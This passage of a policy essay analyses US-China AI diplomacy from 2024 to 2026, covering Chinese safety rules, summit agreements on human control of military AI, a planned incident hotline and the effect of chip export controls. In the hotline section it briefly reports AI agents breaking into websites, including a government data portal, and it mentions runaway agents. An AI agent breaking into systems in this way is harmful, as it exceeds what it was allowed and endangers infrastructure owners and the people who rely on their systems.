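Chinese officials have also published safety frameworks that discuss weapons and loss of human control, but the 2024 and 2025 versions were voluntary. Graylin and Rosenwasser, comparing the three regions, label China's review of frontier models "enforced" and the American and European equivalents "phasing in". China does enforce its review, but the label could easily mislead readers into thinking that it tests for the same dangers. Moonshot, for example, could publish Kimi K3's weights despite the model's weak safeguards. China's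 2023 rules apply to services for the public inside China, so they give regulators little control over weights that foreigners download.

China has also held back a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed the law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. The government gave no reason. Competition with the United States could explain the omission, as could the difficulty of writing one law for so broad a technology.

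Graylin and Rosenwasser see Beijing's discouragement of H200 purchases as the clearest sign that China is not sprinting towards artificial general intelligence. They have a point, since a government that cared only about the next model would have let its developers buy the chips. But a government preparing for a ten-year race might also discourage those purchases, to give its own chipmakers customers.

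Some advocates of American regulation argue that American restraint would strengthen the Chinese officials and scientists who want stricter safety rules. If they are right, Chinese rules should tighten after American rules do and stall after American rules loosen. But China introduced its labelling rules and the Cybersecurity Law amendment in the year after Trump revoked Biden's order. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that if the United States was waiting for China to reciprocate its caution, "the reciprocity had already been there". But if China acted without an American example, its actions don't show that one would help.

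The second half of 2026 fits the theory better, because Chinese officials and companies became more cautious after American developers had paused some of their training. But the summer's hacking incidents could explain both the caution and the pauses. Xi said in Washington in September that AI must develop under human control, although Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Chinese leaders do not seem to need American encouragement to talk about safety, but they would have to give up more to accept binding tests for severe risks. Records of Chinese officials citing American rules to argue for such tests, or citing the lack of American rules to argue against them, would be good evidence for the theory.

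### From Geneva to Washington

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, nineteen months after the first chip controls. According to the American account, both sides described how they approached AI safety, and the US delegation raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, according to the Chinese account. The governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office, but he and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

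Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round of AI talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of the trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Including the talks in those negotiations made it easier to link safety to tariffs and chips, whether or not the governments intended that.

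Later that month, at their summit in Washington, the two leaders agreed to hold another round of talks by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' accounts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the leaders agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", while the Chinese list in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence".

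Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents had broken into websites that year, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an incident and who would staff each end of the line. The published accounts of the September agreement do not include either detail.

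### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after Washington released its rule on renting chips abroad. Shares in MiniMax and Z.ai fell more than 6 per cent on 17 November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

That day China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists", as The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports, but also asked for consultations.

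The meeting went ahead anyway, and Xi broke with custom by greeting Trump at the airport. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

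Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he described a narrower promise, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The narrower version would let an AI system choose targets during an operation that a person had launched. Xi's reported words were more general than either version. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

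Neither side made concessions on chips. Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip Chinese companies could buy under licence. On 20 November Trump said the two countries could develop safeguards together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He signalled that the chip restrictions would stay but that sales of older models might be allowed.

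### What China does when Washington tightens

The Shenzhen meeting is one of several occasions on which an American restriction came close to talks or a truce.

| American move | Chinese response | What happened to talks |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024: wider controls on chips and memory | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day | No second round on AI before Biden left office |
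| May 2025: warning against using Huawei's AI chips | Condemnation and a threat of "firm steps" | China carried on lifting trade measures, as it had promised days earlier |
| September 2025: restrictions extended to subsidiaries of listed companies | Broad controls on rare earths | Both sides suspended their measures after Trump and Xi met in South Korea |
| November 2026: rule on renting chips abroad | Threat of countermeasures | Summit and naval talks went ahead |

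The May 2025 quotation comes from Business Recorder's *China slams US ‘bullying’ over new warnings on Huawei chips*. Star Tribune's *China blasts new US rule banning use of Huawei's Ascend* describes how China kept its side of the truce.

In these cases China retaliated, if at all, by restricting minerals. It is willing to suspend talks over other disputes. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China stopped regular meetings on naval safety until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. It resumed them six months after the United States tightened the chip controls. The same talks took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, during the dispute over rented chips. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers from both sides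 had also met earlier that month to discuss crisis communication.

### Leverage, distrust or neither

Supporters of chip controls often describe them as leverage, which requires Washington to be willing to relax them in exchange for something. The only such bargain so far seems to concern minerals. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding in which the United States held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals, though American officials complained that too few rare earth magnets were arriving. There is no public sign that either government has proposed trading chips for safety commitments, and Bessent said the promise on military AI had nothing to do with competition.

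Fear of further controls may still keep Beijing talking. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and sees Trump as its best option, according to NDTV. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump approves of AI talks partly because he is confident the United States is ahead. If controls preserve that lead, they may also make the American side more willing to talk, though Chan considers an arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

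The opposing view is that controls create distrust. Chinese officials say so openly, and they complained about American restrictions at Geneva and again in November 2026. Distrust might reduce what the talks achieve without stopping them, because governments can keep meeting while telling each other less. Earlier in November, Bessent had expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. That would require some trust, since a test reveals what a government fears and what its own models can do. His account of the results, which Reuters reported on 20 November, did not include such an exchange. The new rule may have prevented it, but the topic may also have been too ambitious for a one-hour meeting with trade, Iran and Taiwan on the agenda.

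A third possibility is that chip controls make little difference to the talks. Neither government wants to mistake a runaway AI agent for an attack, however many chips China can buy, and a hotline commits them to very little.

Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, attributes the November rule to the scandal around Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. If he is right, Washington did not time this large restriction to influence the talks, and it came just before a planned meeting by coincidence. The meeting was not cancelled, which is good evidence against the claim that tighter controls make dialogue impossible. It is weaker evidence about ordinary diplomacy, because Xi was hosting a summit of Pacific leaders and could hardly turn Trump away.

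It is impossible to tell from the record whether the two governments would have agreed on more without the export controls, because Geneva, the Washington summit and Shenzhen all took place while controls were in force. The promises on nuclear weapons and military AI also required little of either country, since neither had announced plans to hand such decisions to a machine.

The next few months may be more informative. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and foreign data centres have until February to obtain licences for their Chinese customers. If China stalls on the incident channel while trade talks continue, that would support the view that export controls create distrust. An American offer of licences in return for test results or a clear definition of an incident would be the first real sign that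 Washington is using chips as leverage for safety.
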